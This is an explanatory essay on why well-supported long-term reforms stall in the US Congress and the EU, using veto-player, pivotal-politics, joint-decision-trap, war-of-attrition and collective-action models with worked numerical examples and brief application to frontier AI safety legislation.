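# Why well-evidenced long-term policies stall in legislatures, and what this means for frontier AI safety law

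## What counts as a stalled reform

Some policies have the support of most experts who have studied them and still spend years in a legislature without a decision. Political scientists treat this as part of political short-termism, which Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, describes as putting short-term net benefits ahead of long-term ones. Ogami's review draws on 57 studies on subjects including climate law, pensions and infrastructure. Inaction also has effects, because the existing law (the status quo) stays in force when a legislature passes nothing.

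A stalled reform is a formal proposal to a legislature, or a law it has already enacted, that lawmakers leave undecided, postpone or suspend without rejecting it on its merits. A bill that a chamber debates and votes down does not count as stalled. The definition does not imply that the reform was good, and lawmakers may have had sound reasons to leave it alone.

### Where a proposal can stop

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which someone can stop a proposal. The US Congress has a long series of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which the chamber then refers to a committee responsible for the subject. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a text and vote on sending it to the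 full chamber. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on and rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so a bill that lacks support usually receives no action rather than a recorded defeat.

A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, which makes it eligible for debate but doesn't guarantee that it will get one. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote to pass the bill. Otherwise, they ask the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the minority nine to four, to set the terms of debate, and a simple majority can then pass the bill.

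Getting a bill through the Senate is harder. The Senate's leader can ask all senators to agree to take up a bill, but a single objection blocks the request. Signaling an objection in advance is called placing a "hold". The leader can instead make a motion to proceed, which senators can debate without limit. To end debate, 16 senators must sign a cloture motion, and two session days later three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 members, must vote for it. Supporters may need those 60 votes twice, first to take up the bill and then to end debate on it, even though passage takes only a simple majority.

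Both chambers must then agree to an identical text. The second chamber often accepts the first one's version. If it does not, the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, which each chamber then votes on. The president has ten days, Sundays excluded, to sign or veto the result, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If all of this does not happen within one two-year Congress, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

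The European Union's process has fewer stages and no deadline at the decisive one. With a few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. It sends the text to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states. According to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, Parliament works through its committees, while in the Council a working party of national experts handles technical points and a committee of ambassadors, known as Coreper, handles political ones. Negotiators from the institutions can meet informally at any stage in sessions called trilogues. The law passes when Parliament and the Council adopt the same text.

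For most laws the Council needs a qualified majority: 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Under the rules in the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, an abstention has the effect of a vote against, so an undecided government that abstains helps the opponents. Four states can also block a law that the other 23 support, if the four are populous enough. On matters that governments consider sensitive, the Council must be unanimous, which gives each state a veto, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*.

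The first reading of an EU proposal, in which Parliament and Council settle their opening positions, has no time limit. Deadlines begin only at the second reading, when each institution has three months, extendable by one. If the two still disagree after that, they convene a conciliation committee, but this has become very rare. According to European Parliament figures, every file agreed in the 2019–2024 term was settled by the early part of the second reading. So when an EU proposal stalls, it nearly always does so at first reading. Files completed at that stage between July 2019 and December 2022 took 13 months on average, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). That average covers only proposals that got through, so it understates how long the typical proposal waits.

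The Commission can also withdraw a proposal at any time before adoption, as heise online noted in *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*. The Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) lists a 2008 Commission proposal on public access to EU documents that had been pending for 17 years. A US bill lapses at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced.

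### Five ways to stall

The stages above produce several kinds of stalled reform, and they call for different explanations.

- Some proposals never get a debate. A member introduces a bill and the committee's chair does not schedule it.
- Others get hearings, and perhaps a committee's approval, but no vote of the full chamber before time runs out.
- One chamber may pass a proposal while the other takes no position. The Commission proposed in September 2018 to end the EU's twice-yearly clock changes, and Parliament voted in favour in March 2019. In January 2024 the Council of the EU's *Seasonal clock changes in the EU* still recorded no Council position and no timetable for one.
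- A legislature may enact a reform and later suspend it, for instance by freezing a rise in the pension age partway through.
- Or it may enact a reform and then move the starting date back before the main duties apply. This differs from a phase-in, where the gradual start is part of the law that members voted for.

In the last two cases a majority once existed, so the difficulty of assembling one does not explain the stall well. Something stopped those reforms later, perhaps their costs becoming visible or a new government taking office.

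### Three claims inside "well-evidenced"

Advocates of a stalled proposal often call it well-evidenced, which can cover the claims that the problem is real, that the proposed remedy works, and that it is better than the alternatives. Each claim needs its own evidence. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment in the Commission* treats them as separate steps in preparing a law. Officials identify the problem, then the options and their likely impacts, then the advantages and disadvantages of each option.

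Evidence that a problem is serious does little to show that a given policy will solve it. Data on how many people a disease kills do not show that a particular programme will save them. Even a good trial of the programme shows only what happened where the trial took place. In *Evidence alone is not enough*, Hardie and Cartwright (2012) argue that proof of past success is not enough, and that policymakers must first ask what they need evidence of. In *Predicting What Will Happen When We Act. What Counts for Warrant?*, Cartwright argues that moving from "it works somewhere" to a forecast for a new place requires many further premises. These might include that the new place has the staff to run the programme and that the same causes are at work there.

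The third claim goes beyond whether a policy will work. A *Book Review* of Cartwright and Hardie's book in the LSE Review of Books (2013) points out that the book deals only with that question, and that a decision also depends on costs, resources and the alternatives.

The EU's AI Liability Directive shows how a proposal can be strong on the first claim and weak on the third. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to adapt national compensation rules to harm involving AI. Even if the problem was real and the directive would have helped, some governments doubted that they needed a second law, because the EU was also revising its Product Liability Directive to include software. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, a law firm's account, reports general indifference among diplomats. Axel Voss, the German member who led Parliament's work on the file, accepted that the two laws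 overlapped but thought the other one had enough loopholes to justify going ahead. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and Voss called the plan a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Both sides could accept the same facts about AI and harm, but they disagreed about what the directive would add.

### Costs now, benefits later

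A long-horizon policy imposes costs soon but brings its main benefits years later, often after the next election. Political scientists also speak of "policy investments", and Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, asks when elected governments will make them.

Suppose a policy costs 10 a year from year 1 and brings benefits of 30 a year from year 15. Over the first 14 years it would cost 140 and bring no benefits. It would then gain a net 20 a year and break even at the end of year 21. Members of the US House serve two-year terms, so seven successive Houses would bear the costs before anyone saw a benefit.

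Whether the policy is worth having depends on how much a later benefit counts today. Economists discount later benefits, so a sum $X$ that arrives in year $t$ has a present value of $X/(1+r)^t$, where $r$ is the discount rate. The first benefit of 30, in year 15, has a present value of about 19 at a 3% rate and about 11 at 7%.

Governments use different discount rates and change them. US agencies must use both 3% and 7% in cost-benefit analyses of regulations, according to *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. A 2023 draft revision of the guidance proposed a default of 1.7%. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recounts that the government adopted a revised version and then rescinded it in January 2025. Cordes, who peer-reviewed the draft, had thought 1.7% too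 low and suggested something like 3%. The UK Treasury uses 3.5%. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommend 3% for most projects and 1.5% for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness.

Over 30 years the example comes out as follows.

| Discount rate | Present value of costs | Present value of benefits | Net |
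|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 480 | +180 |
| 1.5% | 240 | 344 | +104 |
| 3% | 196 | 249 | +53 |
| 3.5% | 184 | 224 | +40 |
| 7% | 124 | 110 | −14 |

The policy's net benefit turns negative at discount rates above about 5.7%. If the costs and benefits continue forever, however, the benefits exceed the costs even at 7%, by 166 to 143. A lawmaker who opposes such a policy may be thinking of the next election, or may apply a higher discount rate or trust distant forecasts less.

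The example also shows why the third claim needs its own evidence. Suppose a rival policy costs the same 10 a year but brings 20 a year from year 5. Over 30 years its net value is 122 at 3% and 56 at 7%, more than the first policy at both rates. Advocates of the first policy could therefore be asking for the wrong law even if they proved that the problem is real and that their remedy works.

### Why proposals might stall

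The three main suspected causes are veto points, coordination failure and low salience. The first concerns the number of veto points and the veto players who use them, meaning the people, parties or bodies that must agree to a change in the law. In a coordination failure, parties who would all gain from acting together don't act because none can rely on the others or because they disagree on what to do. For example, neighbouring countries might all want to stop changing their clocks but disagree on which time to keep. Salience is how much weight voters or politicians give an issue compared with others, regardless of which side they take. A proposal with wide but mild support can lose its place on the agenda to almost any urgent issue.

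The rival explanation is that lawmakers had good reason to wait. The evidence may have been weak on the second or third claim, or a better remedy may have been on its way, as some governments believed about AI liability. This explanation is hard to separate from the other causes, as Jacobs's three hurdles for long-term policies show: electoral risk, which he traces to voters' limited attention; the difficulty of predicting complex effects far ahead; and interest groups that would rather win a larger share now than give something up for later gains. Whether the second hurdle is an obstacle or a reason for caution depends on how sure one is of the policy. Ogami reports a similar dispute over voters' reluctance, which some scholars attribute to a natural preference for the immediate and others to doubt that governments will deliver what they promise.

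The explanations predict different things. If veto points are to blame, a majority should have supported the bill and a minority should have stopped it at an identifiable stage. If coordination failed, most parties should be unhappy with the status quo but split over its replacement. If the issue has low salience, the bill may have hardly any opponents and stall because nobody schedules it. If lawmakers were right to wait, the delay should have brought some benefit, such as better evidence or a cheaper remedy.

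The question is especially pressing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Safety rules would impose costs on a few developers now, while the main benefit would be preventing accidents whose timing and scale experts dispute. Developers release new models every few months, while an ordinary EU law takes more than a year to pass.

### The trouble with studying only failures

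Looking only at stalled reforms to find what they have in common is misleading, as Geddes (1990) shows in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had noticed that fast-growing countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil all tightly controlled their labour movements, and many concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, more repressive countries seemed to grow faster, and repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the wider set of developing countries it accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Other factors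 might hide a real effect, so Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, only to have shown that the successful cases could not establish it.

The same error is easy to make with legislation. Suppose 16 of 20 stalled reforms faced a well-organised industry opponent, and so did 40 of the 50 reforms that passed. The share is 80% in both groups, so these figures give no reason to think that the opposition caused the stalling. The error is especially easy to make with veto points, because every bill that Congress enacts has gone through the same committees and chambers as the bills it left undecided. The existence of veto points cannot by itself explain why one bill passed and another did not, but a difference in who stood at those points and what they wanted could.

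Case studies are still useful, because a close history can show who stopped a bill and what reason they gave, which averages can't. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, take the warning about selection bias seriously for qualitative research, but find that disputes about it sometimes get stuck on misunderstandings about the outcome under study. That outcome is hard to define for stalled reforms, since a bill that looks stuck one year may pass the next. To show that a cause matters, researchers also need to study reforms that passed. There are some to study, since Ogami's review finds that governments do sometimes accept costs now for benefits later, even when an election is near.

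## Models of who can block a law

Bills that pass face the same veto points as bills that fail, so a model of blocking needs to include what the people at those points want. The models below place policies and people on a scale to show which changes enough of those people would accept.

### Veto players on a line

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of veto player. Some are institutions, such as a president or a legislative chamber. Others are parties, because a coalition government usually can't legislate without the agreement of all its member parties. A British-style single-party government therefore has one veto player, while a three-party coalition has three.

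Each player has a preferred policy and likes other policies less the further they are from it. Suppose a carbon tax can range from 0 to 100 euros a tonne and is now 20. Party A wants 50, so it prefers any rate between 20 and 80 to the current one (80 is as far from 50 as 20 is). Party B wants 70 and prefers anything above 20. If both must agree to a change, they can replace the current tax with any rate between 20 and 80. Tsebelis calls this set of alternatives the winset of the status quo.

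Suppose B becomes more cautious and wants 30. It will now accept only rates between 20 and 40, and the winset shrinks to that range. Then a third party, C, joins the coalition:

- If C wants 25, the winset narrows to rates between 20 and 30.
- If C wants 10, it will accept only a cut. No rate suits all three, and the tax stays at 20 although A and B both want it higher.
- If C wants 60, nothing changes, because C would accept everything that B would.

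Tsebelis's proposition is therefore a cautious one: adding a player never enlarges the winset, but may leave it as it was.

When policies lie on a line and every player wants to move the same way from a status quo $q$, the winset runs from $q$ to $2x - q$, where $x$ is the preferred policy of the player closest to $q$. If players want to move in opposite directions, the winset is empty. An election can therefore change a government's views without changing what it can pass. If A's new leader wants 90 instead of 50, the limit is still 40 because of B.

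With two or more issues, how united each player is also matters. Tsebelis imagines three legislators who set the defence and social security budgets by majority vote. Unless their preferred combinations lie on a straight line, two of them can always find a pair of budgets they both prefer to the current one. A divided group can therefore accept more changes than a single person at its centre would. Everything the group would accept lies within $d + 2r$ of its centre, where $d$ is the distance from the centre to the status quo and $r$ is a measure of internal division that is zero for an individual. With $d = 10$ and $r = 2$, the limit is 14 for the group and 10 for the individual. This implies that disciplined parties are harder to move from the status quo than loosely organised ones.

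Tsebelis measures policy stability by the size of the winset, the set of policies that could replace the status quo. If passing a law takes effort, players may not bother to raise a tax from 20 to 22, so a very small winset can have the same effect as an empty one. A large winset only makes change possible, so statistical comparison is needed to tell whether countries with fewer veto players change their laws more.

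### The 34th and the 60th senator

Krehbiel built a similar model for the US Congress. *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996) predicts that supermajority rules cause gridlock under all but extreme conditions, whether or not one party controls both the presidency and Congress. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, give the order of moves. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The senator whose vote would end a filibuster then decides whether the bill goes forward, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote.

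In a simple example, 100 senators are numbered 1 to 100 from left to right, and each prefers the policy that matches their number. The president is well to the left. The example leaves out the House, and senators who are indifferent vote yes.

If senators are numbered 1 to 100 from left to right and the president is on the left, the president will veto any shift to the right, so it needs 67 votes. Those would come from senators 34 to 100, and the 34th, who casts the deciding vote, will agree only if the current law is to the left of their own position. The president will sign a shift to the left, but it still needs 60 votes to end debate. Those would come from senators 1 to 60, and the 60th will agree only if the current law is to the right of their own position. Any law between the positions of the 34th and 60th senators therefore stays in place.

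| Current law | Result | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | moves right to 48, over a veto | 67 |
| 36 | stuck | at most 64 for a move right |
| 57 | stuck | at most 56 for a move left |
| 66 | moves left to 54 | 60 |
| 80 | moves left to 50 | 65 |

When the existing law is at 36 or 57, a majority of senators want to change it but cannot. The extreme laws change the most, because the deciding senator dislikes them enough to accept a large change. In a Senate split about evenly between the two parties, every successful bill in the table needs votes from both. Krehbiel uses this reasoning in *Pivotal Politics* to explain why winning coalitions in Congress are usually bipartisan.

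With a right-leaning president, the stuck zone runs from 41 to 67. Laws between 41 and 60 are stuck whoever is president. A change of president frees only laws near one edge of the zone, in this case those between 34 and 41.

The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, and some of them want to weaken the 60-vote rule, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* President Trump could still veto their bills, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that even sweeping changes might have no effect until 2029. In the model, a bill the president opposes needs 67 Senate votes with or without a filibuster, so abolishing the filibuster would help only bills he would sign.

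The model's core prediction is that Congress passes fewer laws when the stuck zone is wider. According to *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (Gray and Jenkins, 2017), this prediction has had weak support in the data.

### Governments that benefit from the existing rule

Tsebelis and Krehbiel take the status quo as given. Scharpf (1988) asks how it arose and who gains from it. *The Joint-Decision Trap* compares the European Community, the EU's predecessor, with areas of German policy that the federal government and the states (Länder) ran jointly. In both, the member governments made decisions at the central level themselves and had to agree unanimously or nearly unanimously.

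Unanimity works well when governments first set up a common policy. If they fail to agree, there is no common policy, so each will sign only if it expects to gain. Once the policy is running and leaving would be too damaging, the old policy continues if they fail to agree. Even when changing circumstances make the policy fit less well, one government that still prefers it can keep it in place.

The Community's farm policy was Scharpf's main example. It guaranteed farmers prices far above world levels and bought up what they could not sell. Surpluses grew, and the cost of the guarantees rose from about 6 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany paid more into the Community's budget than it got back, so it had reason to want reform, but it had itself insisted on high prices to protect its farmers' incomes.

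In principle, the winners from a reform can compensate the losers. Suppose a common fund pays three governments 10, 10 and 30 a year, and a reform would raise total payments from 50 to 65 by paying them 20, 20 and 25. The third government will veto it. If the other two pay it 6 between them, all three gain. Scharpf argues that such deals break down when nobody can quantify the loss (as with national sovereignty), when its size or timing is uncertain, or when everyone is bargaining over how to share losses. Compensation is especially hard to arrange when a reform's costs are certain and its benefits are diffuse and uncertain, as with most long-horizon policies.

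The trap is also hard to escape because the governments that benefit from their vetoes decide whether to keep them. Scharpf found that they would rather accept a policy they disliked than give up control over later decisions, so the voting rule was even harder to reform than the farm prices. He thought an outside shock or a dramatic decline in results could force a change, and in 1984 the threat of British exit and of the farm policy's bankruptcy did produce a partial one, including milk quotas. Unanimity rules don't create this trap in one-off bargains or in associations that members can easily leave.

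### A vote in the Council

The Council of the EU now adopts about 80% of EU laws by qualified majority, so a single government usually can't block a law, but a group of governments can. Suppose the EU has 450 million people, so the 65% population threshold is 292.5 million, and the Council votes on a proposal as follows.

| Position | States | Population (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 20 | 280 | 62% |
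| Against | 4 | 130 | 29% |
| Abstaining | 3 | 40 | 9% |

The proposal fails because the states supporting it represent 12.5 million too few people, although there are five more of them than it needs. Abstentions count as votes against. If one abstaining state with 15 million people switched to yes, the supporters would represent 295 million people and the law would pass. That government can ask for a lot in return for its vote, although its country has about 3% of the population.

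The rule also protects small states against large ones. A blocking minority needs at least four states, so if three large states with 180 million people voted against a proposal and the other 24 voted for it, it would pass with only 60% of the population behind it. EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote* explains that opponents who fall short of blocking can still ask for a postponement while the Council looks for a solution, if they have at least 55% of the votes needed to block. Measured by population, that threshold is a little over 19% of the EU.

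A law can also stay in force when it is no state's first choice. Suppose the current law is at 50 on the line from 0 to 100, fourteen states with 55% of the population want 0, and the other thirteen want 100. Neither camp has the 15 states and 65% of the population needed to change the law, and each prefers 50 to the other camp's choice, so the law stays at 50. The EU's unfinished attempt to end its clock changes may be an example.

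### Blocking without a vote

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals get a vote, and someone who has it can block a proposal by doing nothing. Fuad Ali (2026) writes in *Why fragmented parliaments stop passing legislation* that 3–7% of bills introduced in Congress become law, mostly because committees filter out the rest. In the US-style version of Ali's computer simulation of legislatures, committee power accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how many bills passed, including its interactions with other settings.

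A committee chair may block a bill despite wanting some reform. Suppose a safety standard is now 40, the chair wants 45, and the median member of the chamber wants 70. If the chair schedules the bill, members can amend it on the floor and raise the standard to 70. That is 25 away from what the chair wants, while the current law is 5 away, so the chair doesn't schedule the bill. If the rules barred amendments, the chair could offer 45, and the chamber would accept it as better than 40.

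Krehbiel's model leaves this out because it lets members amend freely. Magazinnik's slides contrast the model with the work of Cox and McCubbins, who stress the majority party's control of the agenda. The two approaches can predict different outcomes for the same bill. In the table above, a law at 80 moves to 50, but it stays at 80 if a party leader who prefers 80 keeps the bill off the floor.

This kind of blocking leaves little trace. *Revolving Gridlock* describes an attempt to raise the US minimum wage shortly before George H. W. Bush became president. Legislators facing elections did not want to upset either unions or business lobbies. Conservative senators filibustered until Democratic leaders dropped the bill, and neither chamber voted on passing it.

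Even when one opponent vetoes a proposal openly, others may stay hidden. In a model from *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), each opponent loses something if the proposal passes and also loses something by vetoing it in public. If those losses are 10 and 2, an opponent will veto only when the chance that everyone else stays silent is above 20%. When all the opponents know each other's positions, exactly one vetoes and the others stay silent to avoid the loss from vetoing. Reformers who win over that one opponent may then face a veto from another.

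### What the models leave out

The players in these models know what each policy would do, so evidence plays no role. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) drop that assumption in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. A proposer knows which policies are workable and offers one. A responder must approve or reject it, but can judge its merits only some of the time and worries that the proposer picked it for selfish reasons. Their example has eight workable policies, and the responder can judge a proposal a quarter of the time. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides in about 84% of cases, but a responder who cannot judge the proposal approves it only 17% of the time. Overall, only 34% of proposals pass.

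This is close to the position of a legislator facing an expert's bill. The distrust is rational even though most of the proposals are good, so legislators may reject a good proposal and still have had no better option given what they knew. More proposals pass when the responder can judge them more often, which is a reason to build expertise inside legislatures and to involve members in drafting.

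Tsebelis and Krehbiel also treat lawmaking as a single decision. In their models, a player can't wait for better information or accept a loss this year for a gain in ten years. Interest groups and voters appear only through the players' positions, so a scandal or an accident affects the result only if it changes one of those positions. Scharpf allows for change over time and for outside shocks, but does not predict when they will come.

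Positions may also matter less than tactics. Fuad Ali's simulation includes a five-party parliament in which no coalition can form a majority. When members voted according to their own views, 46% of bills passed. When they voted together to obstruct, regardless of the bill, the rate fell to 0.05%. The simulation assumes how 24 invented legislators behave, so it shows only that the same seats and preferences can produce very different outcomes.

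### The case for veto points

Tsebelis takes no side on whether stable policy is good. Whether people want a system that can change the law quickly depends on whether they like the current law. Stability is valuable where the law protects civil rights or where a policy needs time to work. Economists have also argued that governments do better when they can commit not to keep intervening, since businesses and workers plan around the rules they expect.

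Rich Lowry, in a column excerpted in RealClearPolitics' *The Senate Filibuster Hangs By a Thread* (2026), defends the filibuster on the grounds that it forces the parties to compromise and stops temporary majorities from making momentous changes. A law that needed votes from both parties is also harder to repeal after the next election, which should matter to supporters of a policy that takes fifteen years to produce benefits. Reformers reply, in Greene's account, that the filibuster needlessly blocks bills that would help people. Opinions on the filibuster shift with the majority. In August, Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported that Trump was pressing Senate Republicans to end it to pass a voter ID bill. By December, Democrats were debating whether to change it.

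Fuad Ali's simulation gives some support to the idea that veto points filter out extreme laws. In a polarised version, the parliamentary system passed 88% of bills and the US-style one 23%. The bills that passed the US-style system were markedly closer to the average district's views than the bills proposed, while those passed by the parliament were not. But closeness to the centre is a narrow test of a law's quality, and a far-sighted reform could fail it.

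The defence of vetoes is weakest when conditions change but the law stays the same. A veto that protects a good law from a hasty majority also protects it after it has stopped working, as happened with the European Community's farm prices while surpluses grew.

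## Models of why lawmakers wait even when they agree there is a problem

In the models above, a veto player either prefers a proposal to the current law or does not. But lawmakers often agree that the current law can't last and still put off replacing it. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for this delay, and they disagree about what would end it.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

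Some governments run large deficits for years although politicians agree that taxes must eventually rise. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) models this delay as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. Two groups agree that the government must close its deficit but disagree about who should pay. Until they settle this, the government covers part of the gap by damaging means such as printing money, and the resulting inflation hurts both groups. The delay ends when one group concedes and accepts more than half of the new taxes.

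Suppose closing the deficit costs 100, and the group that concedes pays 70 while the other pays 30. Each month of delay costs each group 4. Holding out for another month makes sense if the rival has more than a 10% chance of conceding in that month, since a 10% chance of saving 40 is worth 4. If the split were 55 to 45, the saving would be only 10, and the chance would have to be above 40%. If the split were even, neither group would have a reason to wait.

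In the model itself, a group concedes at the moment when

$$h\,\frac{2\alpha-1}{r}=\gamma\left(\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}-\alpha\right)$$

Here $h$ is the rate at which the other group is likely to concede, $\alpha$ is the share of the taxes that the conceding group pays, and $r$ is the interest rate. $\gamma$ is the share of the deficit that the government covers by damaging means, and $\theta$ measures how badly those means hurt the group. The left side is the expected gain from waiting a moment longer and the right side is the cost, both relative to the total tax bill.

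Delay happens because each group knows its own $\theta$ but not its rival's. If both knew which group suffered more, that group would expect to lose and would concede at once. Without that knowledge, each can hope that the other will give up first. That hope fades as time passes, and the group that suffers more concedes first. So if inflation hurts the poor most, because they have fewer ways to protect their savings, the poor may end up paying the larger share of the cost.

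The model predicts longer delays when the burden will fall more unevenly and when something softens the damage from waiting, such as wages that rise automatically with prices. Long-horizon policies should be especially prone to delay, since much of that damage falls on people who aren't yet part of the bargaining.

Alesina and Drazen's model also predicts that a group may eventually accept a plan it once rejected, because the cost of waiting has grown. They cite France, where Raymond Poincaré's successful programme of 1926 closely resembled his failed one of 1924. In France, Germany and Italy after the First World War, the right wanted indirect taxes and proportional income taxes, while the left wanted levies on capital and steeper income taxes. Britain, where the Conservatives dominated, settled the matter quickly.

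These cases motivate the model more than they test it. French and Italian governments stabilised their finances when the right consolidated power, but Tsebelis's model could explain this just as well by the loss of an opposing veto player. Israel's 1985 stabilisation is better evidence. A national unity government was in office, and the sides reached a formal agreement. The programme repeated many measures the government had earlier rejected, but placed a heavier burden on labour.

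### Not knowing who will gain

In a war of attrition, each group knows how much it would lose from the reform. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that a majority can block a good reform when people don't know how much they would lose, even if everyone is rational and nobody is risk-averse.

This case has the same structure as their main example. Of 100 voters, 40 know they will each gain 2 from the reform. Of the other 60, 20 will each gain 1 and 40 will each lose 1, but nobody knows who will be in which group.

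| Voters | Known before the vote | Actual result | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a gain of 2 | +2 each | for | for |
| 20 | a one-in-three chance of gaining | +1 each | against | for |
| 40 | a one-in-three chance of gaining | −1 each | against | against |

Each of the 60 expects to lose a third, because $\frac{1}{3}\times 1-\frac{2}{3}\times 1=-\frac{1}{3}$, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. Enacting it anyway would have left 60 people better off, with a net gain of 60 ($80+20-40$).

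Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that leaves most voters worse off. Suppose 10 voters know that they will gain 3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 4 and 70 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain a ninth on average, so everyone votes for the reform. Afterwards, 70 people find that they have lost, and they can repeal it at the next vote.

The bias towards the status quo arises because voters learn from a reform they adopt and can undo it, but learn nothing from one they reject and so have no reason to change their minds. Voters may also reject a reform because they expect it to be repealed. In the fuller version of the model, workers must pay for retraining before they find out how well a new industry suits them. If they expect the reform to be short-lived, the higher wages may not cover that cost, so they vote against it. A trial period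 would show who gains from a reform, but it would also give people less reason to adapt.

Compensating the losers could win enough votes to pass the reform, but the promise may not be credible. In the 100-voter case, the winners could promise to cover every loss by paying two-thirds each. The 60 uncertain voters would then each expect to gain a ninth and would vote for the reform. But once it was in force, the 60 winners would be a majority and could vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik raise this credibility problem without solving it. If the 40 sure winners instead paid 0.75 each to fund a flat payment of 0.5 to each uncertain voter, the 60 recipients would outnumber the payers after the reform and could vote to keep the payments.

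Fernandez and Rodrik's real-world examples are the opening of trade in South Korea and Taiwan in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. That fits the model, although business opinion may also have changed because the firms that lost most had closed. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment that shares the article's title, adds that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it with full information. If so, reforms are easier to sustain than Fernandez and Rodrik's model implies, and the first vote matters more.

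### Neighbours and their clocks

Sometimes parties fail to act even when a change need not leave any of them worse off. For example, two neighbouring countries might change their clocks twice a year and both want to stop. Country A prefers permanent summer time and country B prefers permanent winter time. Any difference between their clocks, even for half the year, disrupts trains and cross-border work. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second, and zero represents the present arrangement.

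| | B: permanent summer time | B: permanent winter time | B: keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: permanent summer time | 3, 2 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A: permanent winter time | −1, −1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |
| A: keeps changing | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both countries would do better with permanent summer time or permanent winter time than with changing the clocks. But if both change their clocks, neither gains by stopping alone, so the worst of the three matching outcomes can continue indefinitely. A would adopt permanent summer time first only if it thought B had more than a 25% chance of following, since $3p-(1-p)$ is positive only when $p$ exceeds a quarter. On a busier border, where a mismatch leaves A worse off by 9 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 75%.

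A prisoner's dilemma is a different problem. Suppose the two countries share a fishery and must each decide whether to limit their catch.

| | B limits its catch | B fishes freely |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its catch | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fishes freely | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by fishing freely whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they both end up with 1 although they could have had 3. An agreement to limit the catch would need inspections and penalties, because each country would gain by breaking it. An agreement on clocks would need neither, because once B has moved to summer time, A would only hurt itself by choosing anything else.

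The difficulty with clocks is choosing between two good agreements. Each country can refuse the other's preferred time in the hope that the other will give way, and the talks can become a war of attrition. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) describes a similar problem among legislators who trade votes. Each wants the others' support for a favoured bill but offers as little as possible in return, so a trade that would benefit them all may never happen.

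### A few losers and many winners

Olson's main argument is that large groups can fail to act on interests their members share. A benefit such as a lower price or cleaner air reaches everyone in the group, including those who did not help to obtain it. In a large group, one person's contribution also makes no visible difference. A self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, even if everyone would gain by acting together.

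Policies with concentrated costs impose losses on a few well-organised groups and spread the gains thinly over many people. Suppose a rule would save 10 million people €5 a year each and cost five firms €6 million a year each, for a net gain of €20 million a year. A lobbying campaign costs €1 million and raises the chance of blocking the rule by 20 percentage points. That is worth an expected €1.2 million to each firm in the first year alone, so a single firm would pay for the campaign even if the other four gave nothing.

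An equally effective campaign in favour of the rule would be worth €1 to each of the 10 million people, and they could fund it with 10 cents each. But each of them would get the benefit whether or not they paid. Olson calls such a group latent, meaning that it could act but its members have no individual reason to. Groups of intermediate size may organise if their members notice who is contributing and can bargain with each other. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), explains that one of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, and one of a million gets a millionth.

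Large groups do organise if they can offer something to members alone, which Olson calls a selective incentive. His evidence includes the American Farm Bureau Federation, whose members got priority access to government-paid advisers known as county agents. After an agreement limited the agents' work for the Bureau, membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, although the Bureau was doing more for farmers in Congress. Olson concludes that farmers had joined for the advice, not the lobbying. Falling farm incomes in those years may also have made the dues harder to afford.

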